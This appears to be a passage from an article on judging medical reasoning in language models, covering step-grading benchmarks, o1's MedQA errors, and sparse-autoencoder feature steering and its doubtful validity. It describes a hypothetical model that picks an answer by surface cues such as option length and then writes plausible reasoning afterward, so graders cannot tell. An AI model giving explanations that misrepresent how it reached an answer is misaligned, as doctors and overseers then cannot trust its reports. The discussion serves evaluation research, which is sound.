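The main score balances finding faulty steps against accepting sound ones. GPT-5.4 scored highest among models without special training, at 75.4%. A small model trained on similar examples scored 86.6%, although part of its lead may come from learning how the errors were typically made. Alibaba's QwQ-32B flagged 85.7% of the faulty steps but accepted only 15.9% of the sound ones in the same explanations.

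The trained model found only 53.4% of the errors in which a necessary earlier step was missing. This is a serious weakness for detecting shortcuts, because a model that jumps from a familiar phrase to a diagnosis may leave this kind of gap. The errors are also artificial, so the scores do not measure how well a grader would find the mistakes models make on their own.

Step grades are useful for judging whether a doctor could rely on an explanation, and they can expose right answers with bad arguments. They cannot show whether the model used the written steps to reach its answer. A model that chose spironolactone because of the option's length and then wrote the three steps about aldosterone would get the same full marks as one that had worked through them.

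### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent these activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, so researchers can strengthen it and see how the model's behaviour changes.

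Liu and colleagues used this method to try to correct reasoning errors. OpenAI's o1 had answered 63 of the 1,273 MedQA questions wrong, and they first checked whether those questions were sound. They traced them to the websites they came from and found that 26 were faulty. Fourteen were missing an essential picture, and the website had since corrected an ambiguity in the other 12.

One of the ambiguous questions describes a baby with a heart murmur and asks for the associated abnormality. The website later added muscle spasms to the question, which point to the genetic deletion given in the answer key rather than to the mother's drinking during pregnancy. Without that detail, o1's mistake is hard to count as bad reasoning.

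Leaving out the 26 questions raises o1's score from 95.0% to 97.0%. But the team checked only questions that o1 got wrong, so it would have missed any that o1 answered correctly despite an essential picture being missing. GPT-5.2 Pro flagged problems with six of the 26 questions, while o1 and o3-mini flagged none.

The team sorted the remaining 37 errors by reading o1's explanations. In 11, the model had given too much weight to minor details. For example, it focused on a man's asbestos exposure and overlooked his heavy smoking and weight loss, which pointed to lung cancer. The model may have been reacting to a familiar keyword, but the explanation alone cannot confirm that.

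They then trained a sparse autoencoder on a different model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama derived from DeepSeek-R1. They looked for features that were most active around words associated with reasoning and strengthened them as the model answered. MedQA accuracy rose from 56.8% to 59.7%, and PubMedQA accuracy from 70.8% to 73.9%. A smaller gain on MedMCQA was not statistically significant. Strengthening the features further made the MedQA explanations 73% longer than the unmodified model's, but accuracy fell to 58.9%.

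Liu and colleagues think the gains came from activating useful reasoning pathways, partly because longer explanations were no more accurate within each setting. But models may write more on harder questions, which could hide a benefit from extra length. The researchers also did not test strengthening random features, which they leave to future work. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the chosen features were specifically related to reasoning.

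There is good reason to doubt that features found by sparse autoencoders track reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested features that were much more active in reasoning text than in other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated words into text without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of these features. The study tested the rest with paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording, and with new text that contained no reasoning. None of the features it examined tracked reasoning reliably.

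Surface cues are also a problem when examining a model's internals. A feature that responds to "wait" or "therefore" will be active in most written reasoning, whether or not that reasoning leads to the answer. The result may not apply fully to the features Liu and colleagues chose, because their method penalizes features that respond to only a few reasoning words. But their method also starts from a list of words, and they did not run these checks.

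Activation patching gave clearer evidence on drug names, but tracing the influence of a single name is much simpler than tracing how a model reaches a diagnosis from a whole vignette.
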